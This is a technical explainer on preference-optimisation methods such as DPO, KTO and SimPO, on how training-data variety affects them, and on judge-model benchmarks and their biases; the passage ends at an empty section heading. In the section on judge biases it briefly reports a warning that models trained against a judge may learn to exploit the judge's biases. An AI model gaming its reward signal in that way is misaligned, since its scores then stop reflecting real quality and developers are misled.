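# How Preference-Optimisation Methods Cope with Varied Training Data

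## Preference pairs, the methods that learn from them, and the ways a dataset can vary

Preference optimisation is a stage of language-model training in which developers adjust a model using pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or an AI system has marked as better. Developers usually do this after training the model to predict text from a very large corpus and then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). One reason to use comparisons is that people can often judge which of two answers is better more easily than an expert can write a good one.

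Several methods learn from such comparisons: PPO, GRPO, DPO, IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO. Developers use them on very different datasets. One dataset may contain votes from an internet forum, while another may contain scores that GPT-4 gave to other models' answers. A method that does well on one dataset may do badly on another, partly because of how it uses comparisons to change the model.

### From a labelled pair to a reward model

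Suppose a user writes that her bread dough has not risen after two hours and asks what to do. One answer explains how to test the yeast in warm water and recommends a warmer spot for the bowl. The other advises her to bake the dough anyway. A labeller prefers the first. The resulting preference pair consists of a prompt *x*, a chosen answer *y_w* and a rejected answer *y_l* (the letters stand for winner and loser). It does not include a score, the labeller's reason or how close the decision was.

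To learn from the record, a method needs some assumption about where preferences come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. It gives every answer a hidden score *r(x, y)*, the reward, and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

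Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give even odds. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Only differences in score affect these probabilities, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. No assignment of scores can fit a cycle, in which labellers tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

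The older of the two routes from pairs to a trained model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, developers often take the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train the result as a reward model by minimising

$$L_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

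averaged over the dataset. On the bread pair, this raises the score of the yeast advice relative to the advice to bake. A single pair teaches little. Over many thousands, the reward model has to pick up features of good answers that carry over to answers no labeller has seen, because the next stage consists entirely of such answers.

### PPO and GRPO

In that next stage the developer trains the language model itself, which in this context goes by the name of the policy: a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The goal is to maximise

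$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model at the start of this stage. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are unreliable, or could give the same high-scoring answer every time.

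Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) pursues this goal by sampling answers from the policy. The reward model scores the policy's answer to the dough question, and the training program subtracts β times the log of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. With β at 0.1, a score of 1.2 and a log-ratio of 2, the net reward is 1.0. A second network estimates the expected reward, and PPO raises the probability of answers whose reward exceeds the estimate. PPO also limits each update. Once the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) has moved by more than a set fraction from its value before the update, moving it further in the same direction doesn't improve the objective.

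Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the second network. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each with its group. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, write the advantage of answer *i*, the quantity that determines how strongly training favours it, as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \eta}$$

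where η is a small constant. If four answers about the dough score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation about 1.87, so the advantages are roughly −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The rest resembles PPO, with the same clipping and a KL penalty. The division by the standard deviation has a side effect that bears on unfamiliar prompts. Four scores lying within a hair of one another produce advantages as large as four scores far apart, so small and perhaps meaningless differences in the reward model's output can carry as much weight as large ones.

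Both methods use the labelled pairs only to train the reward model. The policy then learns from new answers that it generates itself, called on-policy data, and methods that work this way are called online methods. A developer can also run this second stage on prompts that no labeller has seen, so the prompts used to train the policy can be more or less varied than the labelled pairs.

### DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues begin from the same KL-penalised goal and observe that, for any reward function, the best policy has an exact form:

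$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Dividing the goal by β and collecting terms gives −KL(π‖π\*) + log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π\* is the optimum. The best policy's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by the exponential of the reward over β, then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is too large to compute for a language model.

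DPO gets round this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logs and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a preference that contains nothing but the policy and the reference model. Putting the policy in training where π\* stood, and maximising the likelihood of the recorded labels, gives the loss:

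$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here *h(y)* is the log-ratio of an answer, which compares its probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model. Multiplying the log-ratio by β gives the answer's implicit reward, and the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected one's is the reward margin.

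Partway through training on the bread pair, with β at 0.1, the log-ratio might be +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The policy then gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gave it, and the rejected answer about 0.37 times. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3, σ(0.3) is about 0.574, and the loss is about 0.554. Before training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was log 2, about 0.693. The odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have therefore risen about twentyfold, while the loss has fallen by only 0.139. At this value of β, if labellers favoured the first answer only 57% of the time, the policy that fits their preferences exactly would still shift the odds by a factor of about twenty.

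The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β times σ(−margin). The value of σ(−margin) is 0.43 at a margin of 0.3 and 0.57 at a margin of −0.3, where the policy ranks the pair contrary to its label. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weighting could make a model degenerate. The weighting also gives a mislabelled pair more weight the more firmly the policy has learned to rank the two answers correctly.

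*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable to train than RLHF. But standard DPO is offline, meaning it learns only from a fixed set of pairs and not from fresh answers generated during training. Its results therefore depend on coverage, the degree to which the data contain the answers a trained policy might give.

### Changing the loss: IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO

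The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but never reaches zero. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace a weakness of DPO to this. If labellers always prefer one answer to another, the Bradley-Terry model can match them only with an infinite difference in reward, and the best policy then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. Real preferences are rarely unanimous, but small samples of them often are. Suppose 80% of people would prefer the yeast advice. A single label is always unanimous, and three independent labels would all favour the yeast advice about half the time (0.8³ is 0.512). Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less from this in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps it from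 reaching the extreme scores that would best fit the data.

Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), needs the same pairs as DPO but replaces the open-ended push with a target:

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The parameter τ has the same role in IPO as β has in DPO. At τ = 0.1, the target gap between the two log-ratios is 5. The bread pair has a gap of 3, so IPO would keep widening it; if the gap were 7, IPO would narrow it. In the IPO paper's simplest case, with two answers, a uniform reference model and unanimous labellers, the IPO optimum gives the winner a probability of σ(0.5/τ), which is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1. The DPO optimum gives it a probability of 1 whatever the value of β. Simulations with three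 possible answers and a handful of comparisons confirmed the pattern. These toy problems, which don't involve a language model, show that DPO's penalty can have no effect. They don't show how often this happens in a network that shares its parameters across millions of possible answers and whose training stops early.

IPO's optimum rewards an answer for its average chance of beating the other answers in the pool the pairs came from. The same yeast advice therefore gets a higher reward in a pool of weak answers than in a pool of strong ones that vary in quality. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this dependence on the pool explicit by writing the IPO solution as a function of the labellers' preferences, the rule for sampling the compared answers, and the reference model.

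KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, does not need pairs at all. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built it on prospect theory, the account by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. It requires only answers with a label of desirable or undesirable. Writing *r* for the log-ratio of an answer, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))] & \text{if desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))] & \text{if undesirable} \end{cases}$$

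where z₀ is an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has drifted from the reference model. The drift matters because raising the probability of good answers in some crude way raises z₀ too and earns nothing. With z₀ at zero, β at 0.1 and both weights at 1, the two halves of the bread pair contribute losses of about 0.450 and 0.475. Unlike the DPO loss on a badly ranked pair, neither can ever exceed 1.

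A set of *n* pairs yields 2*n* KTO examples. The conversion assumes that every chosen answer is desirable and every rejected one undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this assumption naive, since a labeller may well reject a good answer in favour of a slightly better one. Developers can adjust the weights λ_D and λ_U to compensate for an imbalance between desirable and undesirable examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the ratio λ_D*n*_D / λ_U*n*_U between 1 and 1.5, where *n*_D and *n*_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With ten undesirable answers for every desirable one and λ_U set to 1, λ_D should therefore lie between 10 and 15. To check whether KTO's performance depended on its data having come from pairs, they trained Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on only one answer per prompt from the OpenAssistant dataset. This cut the data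 by 72%, but the resulting model still outperformed one trained with DPO on the full pairs.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) takes ordinary pairs and merges preference training with supervised fine-tuning. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, started from an observation about SFT. When they fine-tuned a small model on only the chosen answers from a dialogue dataset, the log-probability of the rejected answers rose as well, since both kinds of answer belong to the same domain and share much of their style. Their loss adds a penalty to the imitation loss on the chosen answer:

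$$L_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = L_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}_\theta = \frac{P_\theta}{1 - P_\theta}$$

Here P is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, so long answers are not at a disadvantage. If P is 0.5 for the yeast advice and 0.4 for the advice to bake, the odds are 1 and 0.67, their ratio is 1.5, and the penalty is −log 0.6, about 0.51. With λ at 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral, this adds 0.05 to an imitation loss of 0.69 per token. ORPO is thus mostly imitation. It needs neither a reference model nor a separate SFT stage. The quality of the chosen answers matters in two ways, because the model learns both to imitate them and to favour them over the rejected answers.

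SimPO also uses ordinary pairs and drops the reference model, for a different reason. The DPO margin measures change relative to the reference model, and an answer can gain a good deal and still be the less likely of the two. In the bread example the log-ratios differ by 3, so if the reference model favoured the bad answer by more than 3 on the log scale, the trained policy still favours it. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that after DPO training only about half of the training pairs had the higher average log-probability on the chosen answer. They made that average the reward:

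$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

|y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and γ is a margin by which the chosen answer has to win. With the same averages as before (0.5 and 0.4 per token), β at 2 and γ at 0.5, the policy already ranks the pair correctly, yet the bracket comes to −0.05 and the loss to 0.72, so training continues to separate the answers with some force.

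The SimPO loss has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues still measured only a small KL divergence after training, which they attribute to a low learning rate, the resistance of large models to forgetting, and a preference dataset that covers diverse domains and tasks. If the diverse dataset does contribute, SimPO relies partly on varied data to keep the policy near its starting point, as the reference model does in DPO, and a narrow dataset should harm SimPO more than DPO. But because they give three causes together, a developer with a narrow dataset cannot tell from their explanation how large the harm would be.

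### How datasets vary

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a preference dataset as drawn in two steps. The first step draws a prompt together with two answers, and the second draws a label that marks which answer won. This gives a natural way to separate the kinds of variety, since a developer can change the number of draws, the source of the prompts, the source of the answers, or who supplies the label.

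The more pairs a dataset has, the less chance affects the result. More labels on the same kind of prompt bring the observed share of preferences closer to the true share, which matters most when the loss treats a unanimous preference in a small sample as certain. Adding pairs also tends to add prompts, so the number of pairs and the number of prompts often change together.

Prompts and tasks differ between datasets more than the shared label "general-purpose" suggests. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, had a language model sort the prompts of several public datasets into twelve categories. Requests for information made up 51% of HelpSteer and 49% of UltraFeedback, but 38% of the Tulu 3 preference mix. Mathematics made up 17% of the Tulu mix and 29% of a dataset called ORPO, which is also the name of a training method. A fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs,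 contained only programming. Differences can also be subtler, as when Karouzos and colleagues train on questions from a Reddit forum for engineers and test on questions from one for cooks. The format stays the same, but the subject and manner of reasoning change.

Answers vary in who or what wrote them, in how good they are, and in how much the two answers in a pair differ. An experimenter can change any of these without changing the prompts. In one set of experiments, Meng and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's prompts but replaced its answers. They had the model they were about to train write five new answers to each prompt, scored them with a small ranking model, and paired the best with the worst. Their other experiments used the original UltraFeedback answers but a different starting model, so comparing the two sets of experiments does not isolate the effect of the answers.

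Labellers can differ in what they want as well as in care and competence. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the probability of a preference as an average over the people who might be asked. A preference of 70% may therefore mean that everyone leans mildly towards one answer, or that 70% of people firmly prefer it and 30% firmly prefer the other. A single label per pair can't distinguish these cases. Datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment collect judgements from people in several countries, partly to tell them apart. When the labeller is a model, it is easy to replace. Meng and colleagues re-ranked their generated answers with a stronger reward model and report markedly better results. However, a new ranker also picks different answers as best and worst, so the pairs change along with the judgement.

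Most published comparisons change several of these things at once. Djuhera and colleagues trained models on different public datasets with all training settings fixed, which removes differences between laboratories. But switching from HelpSteer to the Tulu mix still changes the number of pairs, the tasks, the answers and the labeller.

Variety in the training data is distinct from variety in the trained model's answers, and the two need not rise or fall together. Researchers measure variety in the answers by sampling many of them for one prompt and checking how much they differ in wording or meaning. Karouzos and colleagues found that training on preference pairs that a larger model had helped create for a new domain greatly reduced the loss of performance in that domain, but also made the trained model's answers to any one prompt much more alike.

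Robustness means performance that changes little when the dataset changes. A robust method can still perform poorly. One that wins 40% of comparisons on every dataset is more stable than one that ranges from 55% to 65%, but worse on all of them. How robust a method appears also depends on the training settings. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that the best learning rate for KTO is usually two to ten times the best one for DPO, and Meng and colleagues found careful tuning crucial for every offline method they tried. If a comparison uses one learning rate for all methods, or reuses a rate from one dataset on another, a badly chosen setting can look like sensitivity to the data.

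### The datasets that recur

Most of the evidence comes from a small group of public datasets. UltraFeedback and the first HelpSteer contain ratings of individual answers. Researchers turn these into pairs by marking a higher-rated answer as chosen and a lower-rated one as rejected, so two papers that name the same dataset may use different pairs. The datasets also differ in size, and Djuhera and colleagues attribute HelpSteer's limited effect on the models they trained to its small size.

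| Dataset | Prompts | Source of the answers | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Conversations with an assistant, some seeking help and some trying to provoke harmful replies | Anthropic's language models | Crowdworkers |
| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | Posts on Reddit forums such as AskEngineers and AskCulinary | Reddit users | Reddit users, through their votes |
| UltraFeedback | General instructions, about half of them requests for information | A range of language models | GPT-4 |
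| HelpSteer, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 (Nvidia) | General instructions; the third version adds separate portions for code, science and languages other than English | Language models | Human annotators |
| Tulu 3 preference mix (Allen Institute for AI) | General instructions with a sizeable share of mathematics and code | A range of language models, including Tulu's own SFT model | Mainly GPT-4o |
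| PKU-SafeRLHF (Peking University) | Questions sorted by type of harm, such as cybercrime or violence | Language models | Human annotators, who judge helpfulness and safety separately |

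## Benchmarks and measures used to judge robustness

Researchers test how a method copes with varied data by training a model on each of several datasets and scoring the results. The scores usually come from a judge model that compares answers, questions with checkable answers, tests of the reward model, or accuracy on held-out preference pairs. The same model can do well on some of these tests and badly on others, so the choice of test affects which methods look robust.

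### Win rates from a judge model

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions of the kind people give a general assistant. The tested model and a fixed comparison model both answer each one, and a judge model gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. In the standard version, GPT-4 Turbo is both judge and comparison model. Arena-Hard v0.1 works in much the same way with 500 technical prompts. In MT-Bench, a judge scores 160 answers, spread over 80 conversations, from 1 to 10 without a comparison model. A difference of 0.1 between two MT-Bench averages is equivalent to a one-point difference on each of sixteen answers.

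Raw AlpacaEval win rates depend heavily on length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, and it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. With the comparison model's own terms folded in, it reads

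$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta \ell}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

where θ stands for the quality of the tested model, Δℓ for the difference in length between the two answers, *s* for the standard deviation of that difference, and γ_x for the difficulty of the instruction. The corrected win rate is the average prediction with Δℓ set to zero. Suppose two models are equally good, φ is 0.8, and one model's answers are longer by one standard deviation. The raw win rate of the wordier model is about 65%, and the corrected one is 50%. In the experiment with GPT-4 Turbo, the correction narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

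Correcting for answer length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. For a set of 23 models, *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports lower correlations of 0.746 with the length correction and 0.761 without it, compared with 0.905 for Arena-Hard. These correlations are for models from different developers, often far apart in ability. Ranking a model trained with DPO against one trained with KTO is harder when both share a starting point and a dataset.

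A more immediate problem with Arena-Hard is that its rankings appear to depend on the judge model. Meng and colleagues' published results used a GPT-4 judge that OpenAI has since retired. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports new scores for their released Llama-3-8B models, with GPT-4.1 as judge. The SFT model came first at 26.4%, ahead of SimPO at 20.1%, DPO at 16.3% and KTO at 10.3%. Every preference-tuned model scored worse than the model it started from, which did not happen on AlpacaEval 2 or MT-Bench, and the order of the methods differed substantially from earlier Arena-Hard reports. The models and prompts were unchanged, so the new judge is the most likely reason for the different order.

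Other researchers keep AlpacaEval's prompts but change the judge and the comparison model. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses the benchmark's 805 instructions with GPT-4.1 mini as judge, and compares each trained model with its own starting point. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) uses GPT-4o as both judge and comparison model. The two papers' win rates are not on the same scale, although both are labelled AlpacaEval. In 2026 these benchmarks are still informative within a single study that uses the same judge throughout, and more so if the study adds a second judge, as *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) does for Arena-Hard with GPT-5-mini. Comparisons with older published tables are much less reliable.

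### Biases of the judges

Correcting for length leaves other biases in place. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judge models on pairs of answers that deserved a tie. Some pairs had the same content in two formats, and others paired an answer with a version nearly three times as long. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share on which it chose the other.

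| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

People favour markdown less than most judges do. On a sample of 30 pairs, two annotators chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The length scores are less certain because each comes from only 50 pairs, so a score of −0.12 is a net difference of six verdicts.

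Soumik found almost no position bias, with no judge favouring the first answer over the second by more than 0.04. But the two answers in that test were identical, which makes the tie easy to recognise. Soumik also cites a 2026 benchmark, JudgeSense, in which eight of nine judges defaulted to the first answer in pairwise tasks. Running each comparison in both orders and counting a disagreement as a tie is a sensible precaution. When Soumik combined this with a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning, the best judge agreed with human labels on 71% of 400 MT-Bench comparisons. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes the same biases in models trained specially to judge, so such training does not solve the problem.

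These biases can make one dataset look better than another. If the chosen answers in a dataset are mostly long and full of bullet points, a model trained on it will tend to score higher when Gemini 2.5 Pro is the judge, whether or not the content improves. A related problem arises when the labeller and the judge are closely related models. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval, so a model trained on UltraFeedback may score well on AlpacaEval partly because it has learned the judge's preferences. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which sorts twelve kinds of judge bias into four categories, warns that models trained with a judge as their reward model may learn to exploit the judge's biases.

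### Tests with checkable answers

IFEval contains instructions with constraints that a program can verify, such as a word limit. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems and MATH of competition problems, both with known final answers. HumanEval consists of short programming tasks and is scored by running the generated code. These scores don't depend on a judge's taste, but they cover only part of what makes an answer good. For example, a reply can satisfy a fifty-word limit and still give bad advice.

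Win rates and checkable tests can favour different methods. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), the DPO setting with the highest AlpacaEval 2 win rate scored on average 1.5% lower than the paper's own method on LM Harness, a collection of academic tests. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* reports that combining the two kinds of test, by averaging each model's ranks on length-corrected AlpacaEval and IFEval, raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.746 to 0.925.

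The largest models now solve nearly all of GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, so these tests no longer distinguish between them. Most experiments on preference optimisation use models of one to nine billion parameters, which still have room to improve on them. IFBench, the successor to IFEval, adds 58 new constraints and keeps training and test constraints separate. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) uses IFBench alongside Arena-Hard 2.0, a newer set of 750 prompts that includes creative writing.

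Scores on tests with checkable answers also depend on the mix of tasks in the training data. The Tulu 3 preference mix contains a good deal of mathematics, so a model that improves on GSM8K after a switch to that mix may have done so only because it trained on more mathematics. This kind of overlap could also affect the dataset comparisons by Djuhera and colleagues, which use academic leaderboards and code tasks.

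### Tests of reward models

*RewardBench* (2024) tests a reward model before anyone uses it to train a policy. Its prompts cover chat, reasoning and safety, and each has a chosen and a rejected answer. The score is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. A DPO-trained model can also be tested, using its implicit reward in place of a reward model's score.

RewardBench has lost much of its value for choosing among strong reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version with 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users. In most of the test, the reward model has to pick one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.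 Another part has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and penalises reward models for strong preferences among them. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original. The best reached 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still reports results on both versions.

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from a fixed policy, and the quality of the picks correlated with the models' scores on the new benchmark at 0.87. In PPO, however, reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, and they also fell when the reward model had learned from one dataset, Skywork, and PPO used prompts from another, the Tulu mix. A reward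 model's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will train a policy on unfamiliar prompts.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

The easiest test to run is to set aside some preference pairs and count how often the trained model ranks them correctly. For a DPO model, this can be either reward accuracy or ranking accuracy. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward, which measures how much an answer's probability has changed relative to the reference model. Ranking accuracy is the share in which the policy gives the chosen answer the higher probability.

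Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy in well-known models of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO. Most scored below 60% on common preference datasets. To see why, they trained three small models with DPO on HH-RLHF. In the reported run, which used Pythia 2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrongly ranked pairs when validation loss was lowest. It had mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

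The DPO loss makes such corrections hard. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by *c* on the log scale, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once its loss on that pair falls to

$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

With β at 0.1, a *c* of 3 requires a loss of 0.55, and a *c* of 30 requires 0.05. Long answers can easily have gaps of 30 because their log-probabilities are sums over hundreds of tokens. Training usually stops long before the loss reaches 0.05.

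Chen and colleagues also tracked the Pythia model's win rate during training. At first it rose with ranking accuracy. As the model moved further from the reference model, the win rate fell, even though accuracy and test loss were still improving. The experiment used one dataset, a small model and prompts from the training set, so developers cannot use it to predict when the win rate will start to fall in a larger model.

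Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, explain how ranking accuracy on held-out pairs and win rate can disagree. Held-out pairs contain answers that somebody else chose, while the win rate depends on what the policy generates. Suppose there are three possible answers to the question about dough: the yeast advice, the advice to bake anyway, and an invented story about a product recall. Everyone prefers them in that order, and the dataset contains only the first two. The model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 before training, and 0.2, 0.05 and 0.75 after. The odds of the good answer against the bad one have risen from 1 to 4, so the DPO loss has fallen and the pair is ranked correctly. But the new model wins only about 26% of comparisons with the old one, counting a tie as half a win, because it now usually tells the recall story.

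Zhang and Ranganath prove that win rate, up to a rescaling of the preference probabilities, is the only evaluation that respects both what people prefer and how often the model gives each answer. Their proof doesn't settle whose preferences to use or which model to compare with. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likewise concludes that accuracy on preference decisions does not by itself show that a model generates better answers. Held-out accuracy is still a sensible check on a reward model that will score answers like those in the pairs, but it is weak evidence of how well a policy generates answers.

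### Measuring the variety of a dataset

Judging whether varied data helps or hurts also requires a measure of variety. The coarsest is a count of task labels, such as the twelve categories Djuhera and colleagues used. By this measure, a dataset is diverse if its prompts are spread evenly over many categories, so a thousand mathematics problems by a thousand different writers would count as one kind of prompt.

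The same thousand problems would score as varied on distinct n-grams. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and the measure divides the number of different n-grams by the total number. "The dough rose and the dough fell" contains six two-word runs, five of them different, for a score of 0.83. The measure depends only on wording, so typing errors raise it. It also tends to fall as a text gets longer, so comparing datasets of different sizes requires samples of equal length.

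Embeddings come closer to meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts close together, and a dataset counts as diverse if the average distance between its texts is large. The average can mislead, since two tight clusters far apart may score as high as an even spread. The Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng proposed in 2022, deals with this by estimating how many effectively different items a set contains. It starts from a table *K* of similarities between all *n* items, with 1 for identical items and 0 for unrelated ones, and computes

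$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\!\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*. Take two prompts about bread and two about a Python error, with no similarity across the subjects. If the prompts within each subject are identical, the score is 2. If their similarity is 0.8, it is about 2.8, and four unrelated prompts would score 4. Everything depends on the similarity measure: one that groups texts by subject and one that groups them by style can rank two datasets in opposite orders.

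These measures treat each text separately, but a preference dataset consists of pairs. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) proposed three ways to compare preference datasets for training reward models: how much accuracy improves when the data is doubled, how much it falls when some of the labels are flipped, and how similar the embeddings of the two answers in a pair are. Only the last describes variety directly. By that measure, HH-RLHF has many more pairs with near-identical answers than UltraFeedback. Yet training on pairs with dissimilar answers, rather than on a random sample of the same size, often helped a reward model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to those with a billion or more.

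Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, judge the difficulty of a preference pair by its reward margin under an already trained DPO model, treating pairs with small margins as difficult. Two answers can differ completely in wording and still have a small margin. The margin also depends on which model is used to compute it.

### Average and worst-case performance

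An experimenter who trains a method on several datasets has to combine the resulting scores. For example, method A might score 60, 58 and 40 after training on three datasets, while method B scores 52, 51 and 50. A has the higher mean (52.7 against 51), but B has the better worst case (50 against 40) and varies far less. A developer who can choose the training data would pick A and avoid the third dataset. Someone who has to accept whatever data users supply might prefer B.

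The plain mean treats the three datasets as equally likely. If the first two are equally common, B has the higher expected score when data like the third make up more than about 43% of cases.

The SFT model's starting scores also matter. If it scored 45 on the tests for the first two datasets and 30 on the test for the third, then A gained 15, 13 and 10 points, and B gained 7, 6 and 20. Measured by gains, A has the better worst case, at 10 points against B's 6. A low final score may reflect a hard test more than a fragile method, so a study that reports only final scores can rank the methods wrongly.

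Random error limits what any of these summaries can show. *LSC-DPO* reports Arena-Hard v0.1 scores with 95% intervals that extend up to about two points either way. If all six scores in the example had independent errors of that size, the uncertainty on the difference between the two means would be about 1.6 points, only slightly less than A's lead of 1.7. The ten-point gap on the third dataset would be much larger than that uncertainty. Neither comparison accounts for variation between training runs, which experimenters can measure only by training each method several times on each dataset.

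## Which answers a dataset lets a method learn about

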